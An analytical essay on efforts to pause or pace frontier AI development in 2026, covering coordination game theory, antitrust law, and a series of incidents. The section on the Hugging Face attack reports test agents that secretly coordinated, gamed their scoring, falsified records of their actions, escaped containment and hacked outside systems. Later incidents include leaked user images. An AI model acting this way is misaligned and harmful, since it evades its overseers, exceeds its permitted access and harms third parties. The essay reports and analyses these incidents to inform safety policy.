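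Suppose two teams would each get no more from a rival's success than from a disaster, and their capabilities could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If both teams can see both capabilities, the team behind has nothing to lose by cutting its safety level to zero. The team ahead can then stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead. The lead averages one third, so the chance of disaster averages two thirds. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, each chooses a safety level of one half, where the added risk of disaster from a further cut would cancel out the better chance of winning. The chance of disaster is then 50%.

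Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that extra teams, and extra enmity between teams, can increase the danger. They also found that teams take more risk when they know more about one another's capabilities, a result they called surprising. The information in their model is about who is ahead. Every team already knows how much risk it is taking, whereas the companies in the two-company model may disagree about that risk. So publishing evidence of danger can help, even though publishing who is ahead can hurt.

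The same report often contains both evidence of risk and information that could fuel the race. When an outside evaluator finds that a model can nearly automate AI research, the finding gives a government a reason to worry, but it also shows competitors how far ahead the model's developer is. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's October assessment to avoid helping other developers, and in doing so also withheld information about the risk.

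### Anthropic's case against stopping alone

In *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, Anthropic reported that it was handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. It worried that small faults in today's models could compound as those models built their successors. It wanted the world to have the option of a pause, and it expected to join one if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably paused too.

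It argued that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider public deliberation that was missing. If the least cautious developers caught up, everyone could be less safe. For a pause to be effective, several well-resourced companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". The lack of an adjudicator is a serious gap. As Anthropic acknowledged, no institution yet has the authority and technical skill to decide that a model is too dangerous to build.

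Nicholas Felstead, a legal researcher who quotes these passages in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), pointed out a difficulty with the argument about the least cautious. Each company might believe that it is more careful than its competitors and so conclude that it should keep going, but at most one of them can be the most careful.

A company in an assurance game would likely offer to stop if others do. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma has a motive to make the same offer, because it gains when its rival pauses and could then race ahead. A rival can therefore learn little from the offer alone. The offer is more credible if the company accepts verification, since a company that meant to cheat would not want inspectors, or if it gives something up before anyone else has moved.

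The conditions were also easily lost when others repeated the call. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reported that the company was urging an industrywide pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) described a call for the major laboratories to slow down or temporarily stop. A reader of either could reasonably have asked why Anthropic didn't go first, without knowing that the company had already answered that question.

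### What the employees asked for in July

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July turned to the government because of competition. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down on its own, and that the world lacked the tools to slow all frontier development deliberately. Society, they wrote, "may need the option to buy time". They asked only that the US government support international work on the technology and rules needed for a slowdown.

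The letter's signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They named no threshold, proposed no law and set no date by which the tools should exist. They saw a real risk that AI capabilities would outrun people's ability to understand or control them, but they did not mention extinction. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argued that this restraint was the letter's strength, because people could sign it without agreeing on how bad the danger was or whether it was time to act.

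Many senior people signed, including Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders. Other signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen; Google DeepMind's head of safety and alignment, Anca Dragan; and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the request. Mowshowitz noticed that Elon Musk's AI company was conspicuously absent.

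An early count, which Mowshowitz reprinted, compared the number of signatories at each company with its staff numbers from LinkedIn. By that count, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed (546 people), compared with 3.3% at OpenAI (350) and 1.9% at Google DeepMind (199).

These shares are a poor guide to how many employees agreed, since the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior staff and nobody knows who else saw the letter in time. The senior names matter more here because, after 28 July, Pachocki knew that Amodei wanted the option to slow down, and Amodei knew that Pachocki knew. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed, described a problem close to the one in the two-company model when he said that no single actor was willing to stop alone, so they had to coordinate.

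Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the wording let signatories and readers believe different things. In his view, readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models that sometimes break out of their enclosures and hack other companies, while many signatories meant machines that could wipe out humanity. He compared the opening sentence, which says that a good future "is not guaranteed", to engineers promising that a bridge would improve commutes when some of them expected it to collapse. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but thought it was the right choice.

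Both have a point, but the ambiguity makes a pause harder to achieve. The letter made it common knowledge that leading people at rival companies wanted the means to slow down, but not how dangerous they thought racing was. Two signatories who privately put the danger at 2% and 10% could have signed the same sentence in good faith, and would disagree as soon as somebody proposed to stop.

### Amodei's three steps and the replies

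By early September some employees wanted more than preparation. Pachocki wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the companies' temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that all frontier developers needed to pace their work predictably and in a way others could verify.

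On 12 September Amodei published a plan with three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. He took the idea partly from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, without waiting for other companies.

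In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance could be verified. The steps could overlap or happen out of order. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if the companies spent it on alignment.

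The evaluators are useful even if they cannot measure alignment. A company that wants to pause only if its rivals do needs to know whether those rivals have paused, and evaluators who work inside each laboratory, with desks, badges and company laptops, can tell it. They cannot prevent cheating, but they can shorten the time a company benefits from it.

Altman replied within about a day. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote, adding that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access. Musk replied "Dario is right", as Constantin reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026). Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, also responded publicly that day, according to Vanderpool's (2026) summary of a later lawsuit. But Mark Zuckerberg did not want to take part in a joint slowdown, according to Liz Hoffman's *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*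 (2026). Meta's chief scientist had signed the July letter, so a company's senior researchers may want a slowdown that its chief executive will not join.

Altman's promise on evaluators was more specific and easier to check than his agreement to pace. Agreeing to "pace" did not commit anyone to a particular speed. To set one, the companies would have had to talk to each other about how fast each planned to go.

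### Why rivals may not simply agree

American competition law makes that conversation risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition, but they treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal in themselves, without this weighing. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

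The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies bind themselves. Felstead illustrates this with a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which each developer tests its models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the other developers, who pause work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, though one company's failed test still holds back another company's product. A formal agreement among the companies carries the most legal risk.

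The same features that would make a pause dependable would thus help to prove an illegal agreement. Commitments, notifications, verification and consequences for cheating are all evidence that the companies struck a deal and of what its terms were.

Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding endangered public safety, and the court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be kinder to AI companies because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who weren't party to any transaction. A company's lawyers would still have to plan for years of litigation, damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses, and action by state attorneys general, who don't have to honour a federal promise of leniency.

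Amodei therefore wanted a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety without creating a legal problem by doing so. The government would only have to permit the discussions, not take part in them. The European Union could not give such permission because, as Constantin noted, it abolished individual exemptions in 2004.

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers and was the White House AI czar until March, told the companies to slow down if they wanted to. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that if they didn't want superintelligence, the easiest way to avoid it was "to agree not to build it". He told them to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also rejected an approval process that would replace product liability,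 the law that makes companies pay for harm from their products.

Sacks is right that each company is free to slow down by itself. His answer works if each company would be better off pausing whatever the others did, which in the two-company model means a danger above 11%. It doesn't help companies that would pause only if they expected the others to. Sacks's own wording also describes an agreement not to build something, which the Sherman Act may forbid.

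Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, was also skeptical. He said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation. Godoy reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (2026) that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Gold reported some sympathy in Congress in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026), where senators had worked on a narrow exemption earlier in the year, before Amodei's essay.

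On 18 September, six days after the essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI down. They argued that paying subscribers would get less for their money. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reported that the plaintiffs had built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs also cited the July letter.

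Whatever its outcome, the suit puts companies in an awkward position. Public statements are the easiest way to create common knowledge, and a company that hears its rivals promise to slow down has more reason to slow down itself. But a plaintiff can present the same exchange of promises as evidence of a conspiracy. A careful lawyer would advise each chief executive to say less, which would leave the other companies unsure whether their rivals plan to slow down.

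A law that required developers to stop at a stated level of capability would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution and the least likely to happen soon. He also suggests that the federal agencies publish guidance on which safety arrangements they would judge on their merits. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies can already do more joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. That may well be true of sharing test methods, but a promise to hold back a product is harder to fit into existing law.

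### What Anthropic did alone in November

A company that cannot safely make an agreement can still act first and hope that others follow. In his November essay, Amodei combined steps Anthropic would take by itself with rules he wanted Congress to impose on everyone. Anthropic's own steps were the pretraining delay of at least six weeks and the 14-day waiting period.

He proposed that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. The wait would apply to models significantly more capable than earlier ones. The law would also require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators and some means of pacing the frontier as a whole. He wanted federal rules to be mostly a minimum that states could exceed, and he did not want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits over harm.

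Amodei thinks other companies might follow one company's responsible practices even without a law, a theory he calls the "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He sees similar effects with customers and the press.

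In the two-company model, this reduces the penalty for pausing alone. If better recruits and a better reputation raised the lone pauser's payoff from −5 to 0, pausing alone would be worthwhile above 6% instead of 11%. The assurance game would disappear, because any company willing to join a pause would also be willing to start one. But recruits may not be worth that much. A company can easily copy the practice of giving an evaluator a desk, but copying a six-month halt means giving up a large part of its lead, and keeping a few job candidates who would otherwise be disappointed is unlikely to make up for that.

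### Whether the calls serve the companies that make them

Sacks had already questioned Anthropic's motives in October 2025, when he accused Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that Anthropic was frightening people to get rules that suited it. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Semafor's technology editor, Reed Albergotti (2025), thought this was a convenient accusation for Anthropic's opponents. After many years of judging corporate spin, he believed that Clark and Amodei were sincere.

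Events in 2026 gave suspicious readers more grounds for doubt. Fudan University noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially to go public, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, only days before its June post. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies asked Congress and regulators for an exemption that sounds much broader than Amodei's narrow waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, but they also proposed a way to structure safety talks.

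To represent the suspicion in the two-company model, we need only raise each company's payoff from a joint pause from 4 to 7, since both would save the cost of training and keep charging for their existing models. Both would then prefer a joint pause to a joint race even if AI posed no danger, though each would still be tempted to break the pause. They would be an ordinary cartel, but they would want the same exemption as companies that sincerely feared AI, so a request for one is almost no evidence that the danger is real.

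Other parts of Amodei's plan are harder to explain as an attempt to form a cartel. A cartel would not normally invite outsiders to watch it from inside and publish what they find, even if it kept the right to redact. It would also want protection from lawsuits for companies that comply with safety rules, and Amodei opposes that protection. His proposed waiting period would apply to companies that had just made a large advance. The leader would give up some of its advantage, because a competitor some months behind could keep using its existing models to catch up.

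Some of the suspicion remains. Amodei recommended coordinated pacing partly because companies could do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concluded from Anthropic's record that it sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. Legislators can't be sure of a chief executive's motives, but they can ask whether each proposal would be worth having even if he were a cynic. Embedded evaluators and a waiting period pass that test, but a broad antitrust exemption without oversight does not.

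### Whether the steps are far too small

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, accepts Amodei's direction but objects to the speed. In September he compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing down to about 50. After the November essay, he decided that 85 km/h would have been a fairer figure for the plan.

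*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) assumes that there are six more generations of Claude before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, and that nothing advances during each 14-day wait. Under these assumptions, which the paper regards as generous, the waits add 84 days in total.

The same arithmetic gives 360 to 540 days for the wait that Amodei proposed writing into law, which is close to the extra year or two that he said could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic's own wait provides less than a quarter of a year, so it falls well short by Amodei's standard as well as by Häggström's. Most of the benefit depends on a law that Congress has not passed.

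Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and a first small step, and it is a reasonable way to find out what a company loses by waiting and whether staff can work around the wait. It is a weak signal to rivals, because a company that thought the danger was 2% could accept two weeks for its reputation. OpenAI can therefore learn little from it about whether Anthropic would accept 90 days.

Häggström thinks Anthropic should adopt the longer wait, or stop altogether, without any guarantee from OpenAI. He believes anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay it. The two-company model is closer to this view than it looks, because its companies count only their own losses. If they also counted harm to everyone else, raising the loss from 100 to 1,000, pausing alone would be worthwhile above 1.1%.

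That result still depends on the assumption that one company's pause removes half of the danger. Anthropic argued in June that its pause would remove much less, because less careful developers would take the lead. Häggström is among those who want a company to stop and tell the public why, hoping the shock will persuade others. If he is right about the shock, a lone stop could achieve far more than just taking one company out of the race. No leading company has tried this, and a six-week delay in one training run, while research and sales continue, is too mild to show whether it would work.

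Mowshowitz objects for a different reason. He thinks the Race to the Top cannot be separated from the race to build superintelligence. Anthropic sets an example best when it is near the front, and to stay there it has to keep making more capable models, which pushes its rivals to do the same. He might accept this if the standards at the top were high enough, but he considers them "woefully inadequate". Amodei admits the tension, but answers that the example still has some effect when a company is not in the lead, and that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. But if a company can set an example without leading, Anthropic has less reason to insist on the lead.

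## What accidents and alarming findings have changed

Häggström hopes that a company could shock its rivals by stopping. An accident might shock them without any company having to stop first. If an AI system did something plainly dangerous in public, company directors and government ministers could see the danger without following an argument about training or trusting an expert's probability estimate, and each would know that the others had seen it too. There were enough accidents and alarming findings in 2026 to compare this hope with what governments and companies did.

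### What an accident is supposed to do

Political scientists call such an event a focusing event. In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, sudden disasters that draw citizens' and policymakers' attention to a problem and often lead them to press for solutions. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most of these events change which issues dominate a field of policy. They can also lead interest groups to organise, some to widen the issue and others to contain it. After an oil spill, for example, an environmental group will want to discuss drilling in general, while the oil company will prefer to discuss the captain of the ship.

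Attention to a disaster does not always lead to a new law. The theory builds on the work of John Kingdon, who thought that policy changes when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political mood come together. A disaster can open a "window of opportunity" for such change, according to *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, but some disasters change far more than others. In a lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare, Thomas Birkland linked attention to media coverage, damage and deaths, and the scope of the disaster, among other things. He knew of only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, that had influenced state policy as much as the other disasters he showed. In his later model, summarised in Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*, governments learn from experience that builds up over several events, so a single event may not be enough for them to learn from.

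A warning shot is an accident or near miss that reveals a danger before a catastrophe happens. People who count on warning shots expect those who notice a small version of the danger to also guard against the large one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, argued in 2017 that nothing would serve as a fire alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. His essay *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* draws on a 1968 experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded to the smoke 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who ignored it responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thought the students who stayed put feared looking foolish more than wasting effort. In a passage reprinted in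 Isegoria's *What’s a fire alarm for?*, he observed that an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door, but it creates common knowledge, so you can leave without losing face because you know everyone else knows there is a fire.

He expected no such signal for AGI. According to *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, people had at various times proposed chess, Go, art and driving as signs that AGI was close, but AI managed all of these without wide agreement that AGI was near. The guide distinguishes fire alarms from warning shots, of which its typical example is an AI trying to break out of a lab.

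These theories predict different things about a year with many AI accidents. If Birkland is right, attention should rise sharply, groups should fight over what each accident means, and rules should change where somebody had a proposal ready, especially if people were hurt. If warning shots work as hoped, the precautions should cover the whole class of danger and stay in place after the specific fault is repaired. If Yudkowsky is right, many individuals should be alarmed but still disagree about whether it is time to act.

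### The recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April but gave it only to selected organisations, because it was unusually good at finding software flaws that attackers could use. The limited release was meant to let defenders repair their systems first. Outsiders can verify this kind of danger fairly easily, since the people who maintain a program can check whether a reported flaw is real.

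The government's intervention in June was much harder to check. On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could be sure of complying only by switching both models off for all customers. *Fable's return and fallout* noted that this was the first time a government intervention had led to the suspension of general access to a model.

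The government's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known flaws, and it found that other public models could discover them without any jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases. This account comes from a company that was losing sales, and the government published no technical case to compare it with.

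The government may have had other reasons. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to supply a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In *Who pulls the plug?*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya said the suspension could not be understood apart from that dispute. Anthropic said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was equally capable. If that is correct, the danger alone does not explain why officials singled out Fable 5.

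The suspension lasted some weeks, and subscribers regained access to Fable 5 before 12 July. Government restrictions also delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. Anthropic's other models stayed on sale throughout, and the directive did not forbid anyone from training a stronger model.

This was the fastest stop of the year and the one with the least clear reason. A government can stop a company it has legal authority over without persuading it, but because officials never explained what they had found, other developers learned nothing about which dangers to avoid. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

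### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, in an environment it meant to isolate from the internet. Some of the tasks were impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, each a copy of a model working on its own task, found a way to leave messages for one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about how to cheat the automated scoring. About 700 of the agents later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because they expected to find something useful there.

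No person had told the agents to attack anyone. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway, while others refused. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot", and it matches the standard example very closely.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out a shared internal service. Security staff fixed a known vulnerability and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. The leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board. By 8 July the agents had built another message board, and within days they were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion.

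This is a small example of the danger Wei Dai described, that fixing a visible problem removes the reason to wait while a hidden one remains. Here, though, a team in the same company had noticed the hidden problem, the message board, six weeks earlier.

Outsiders could check more of this incident than of any other that year, but OpenAI set limits. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. The transcripts were so many and so long that the investigators had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable. OpenAI chose which dates they could investigate and could redact anything that was not already public. The investigation did not cover the planned repairs or the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems by the agents under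 investigation. METR took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The investigators admitted they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting them in future, but they stood by their conclusions.

METR and OpenAI explain the agents' behaviour slightly differently. OpenAI considers the search for solutions to the test a primary driver, while METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scoring worked and were less focused on stealing answers. The agents were wrong about the scoring, so the attack gained them nothing. A sceptic can see the incident as software pursuing a badly designed test too hard, while a worried reader will notice that hundreds of agents organised themselves and looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done, with some small successes in roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. The incident is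 strong evidence that agents can get out of a test environment and cooperate, but much weaker evidence about whether a more capable model would try to take control from people, which is the step in the argument that critics of a pause usually reject.

### OpenAI's two pauses

After discovering the attack, OpenAI stopped the tests, locked away the model mainly responsible, and suspended research in which frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It gradually resumed this research. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, as it announced on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August.

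This was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Smaller training runs, other research and work on products for customers continued. Sam Altman said OpenAI still expected to "ship great new models soon" and that only later releases would be affected.

The announcement also involved a conditional pause. OpenAI's internal safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, committed the company to pausing development if a model reached a "Critical" level of hacking ability. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached that level. According to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026), the two-week pause had already started in late July, so this finding can't have started it. The finding did lead to stricter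 rules, and a significant share of the work on Astra stayed paused until it could meet them.

Meanwhile, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. By November the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI had good reasons to revise a policy that had not prepared it for accidents during its own tests. But it was also free to change its own commitment, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether a change had improved or weakened it.

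Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause and argued that pacing means giving yourself "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or necessity. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) cautioned that nothing guaranteed OpenAI or Anthropic would take enough time, and listed several senior safety staff who had recently left OpenAI.

On 20 September an agent that should have had no internet access sent questions to a public chatbot. This was trivial compared with what happened in July, but OpenAI responded more broadly, stopping its most capable models from running at all until 1 October. The gap was in repairs the company had announced only a month before. It promised not to restart the models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further by attacking it.

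Kahn reported that OpenAI had by then acknowledged dozens more incidents. Some had affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and in some the agents had leaked ChatGPT users' private images. Transluce, an independent research firm, had found evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company had moved training and evaluation into offline environments to contain its models. It had also set its strongest models to attack the boundaries of those environments, and they found new ways out.

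The two pauses took up 25 of the 73 days between 20 July and 1 October, about a third. OpenAI reported that they substantially delayed its frontier research. Neither pause changed what other companies were allowed to do, and OpenAI decided when to end both.

### The request to pause cryptography research

The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, reportedly asked for a much narrower pause. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and they told the government. The NSA then asked both companies to stop the work and leave any further research to a small team that would coordinate with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*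 (Faisal, 2026).

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reported a request to pause, but could not establish whether all the companies had complied. He wrote that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. The NSA later pushed back on the reports, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

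On 5 December the two companies issued a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They did not announce a pause, but they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also argued against slowing down, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that halting legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making the same discoveries.

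Most people can understand why broken encryption would be bad, but almost nobody could check how close encryption was to being broken. Neither the companies nor the government named the affected standards, and speculation grew increasingly dire, as *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) described. On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", but in a statement issued the same day with two other federal bodies, it found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

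The secrecy is easy to defend, because publishing the evidence could help people attack the systems it concerns. The same will be true of some other dangers, including weapons. The public may never be able to fully check a reason for a pause that rests on such dangers, so the practical question is whether enough trusted people in enough countries can.

### Does a narrow danger produce a stop?

The events suggest that narrow, concrete dangers lead to fast, narrow stops, while general dangers lead only to statements.

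| Event | Danger | What stopped | For how long | What went on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | A way round one model's safeguards | Access to two models | Some weeks | Anthropic's other models; training |
| Hugging Face, July | Agents leaving a test and attacking a company | Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | Smaller runs, other research, products |
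| Second escape, September | A gap in OpenAI's repaired containment | All running of its most capable models | 11 days | Training at other companies |
| Cryptography, December | Weaknesses in codes now in use | Nothing that the companies announced | Not known | Safety testing; the move to new codes |

The stops in the first three rows fit the first half of the pattern fairly well. People acted within hours or days once those with authority saw a definite fault, and they stopped only the models or the company concerned. Meanwhile, the general worry about losing control had led to the employees' letter in July and a one-page accord at the White House in September, but neither stopped any training.

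Cryptography does not fit this pattern, because the danger was very narrow and yet the public result was only a statement. Anthropic's training delay in November is an exception in the other direction, since no security incident forced it. The record is also incomplete. VandeHei reported that the government had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, mostly out of public view, and he compared this to a secret regulatory regime. If he is right, there may have been more stops than outsiders know of, but secret stops do not show other companies or countries that stopping is normal.

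Even so, there is a good reason to expect the pattern, because an accident answers all four questions that anyone calling for a pause has to answer. The answers might be that agents got out, that it happened last weekend, that engineers need time to close the gap, and that work can resume when they have closed it. A director can present those answers to a board. But this justification for a pause ends when the repair is finished, so it cannot support a longer pause for problems that nobody has yet seen in an accident.

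### How an accident loses its force

Nobody died in any of these incidents. In Birkland's list of what draws attention to a disaster, damage and deaths come just after media coverage, and a break-in at a little-known company does badly on that measure. The leaked images and the affected government websites brought the harm closer to ordinary people, but still left no victims whom a politician could easily name. This suggests that an accident that serves only as a warning may not do enough harm to change policy.

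People also tend to blame one company for an incident. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a director at a rival company would naturally conclude that OpenAI was careless, without raising their estimate of the danger in their own training runs. But other companies had similar problems. Anthropic had reported agents escaping test environments to cheat, and METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. When Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had hacked an outside system, the incident was attributed to a setup error by an independent testing company, as Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) recounts. METR wanted companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most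 serious to deeper investigation, which would make any shared cause easier to find.

A specific repair shortens a pause more than anything else. OpenAI could rebuild a service, isolate its test environments and monitor its agents more closely. Users of vulnerable codes can switch to newer ones, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027. These repairs are clearly worth making, but they also let everyone treat the matter as closed, even though containing an agent does not change what it would do if it got out. To change that behavior, OpenAI also trained its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from other agents. It is much harder to show that this training worked than that a network connection is closed.

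How people categorize an accident also affects what governments do about it. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* describes how people with a policy to promote use stories to establish what an event means. Amodei used the Hugging Face attack to argue for pacing, and Senator Bernie Sanders used it for his own purposes. OpenAI's August announcement had "cyber-critical capabilities" in its title. Governments can act more easily on hacking because it is a familiar problem with established experts, budgets and agencies, but their response is then likely to focus on hacking. Birkland found something similar in American disaster policy, where the focus on homeland security after September 2001 drew attention away from natural hazards and contributed to the failures after Hurricane Katrina.

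### Which theory fits

Birkland's account fits the year best. Attention rose, and groups fought over what each event meant. Changes came fastest where somebody already had the means to make them, such as an export-control power or a set of new cryptographic standards. OpenAI even learned something from repeated accidents, since it reacted more strongly to one stray agent in September than its staff had to the first signs of a swarm in May.

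Warning shots only partly met the hopes placed in them. OpenAI recognised the warning, said so publicly, and took precautions that went beyond the hole its agents had used. A broader response would have been for other frontier developers to stop too until they knew whether their own models would do the same, but they did not.

Yudkowsky was right that no single event would produce agreement. For years writers had used an AI breaking out of a lab as the obvious example of a warning, but when one did, informed people still disagreed about how much it mattered. His explanation, that people are afraid of looking foolish, fits less well. By mid-September Amodei, Altman and Musk had all publicly supported slowing down, so that fear can no longer have been the main thing holding them back. The comparison with a fire also leaves out that a company that stops training first may lose its lead, whereas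 a student who leaves a burning building first loses nothing if the others stay.

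## Moratoria that scientists and governments did agree on

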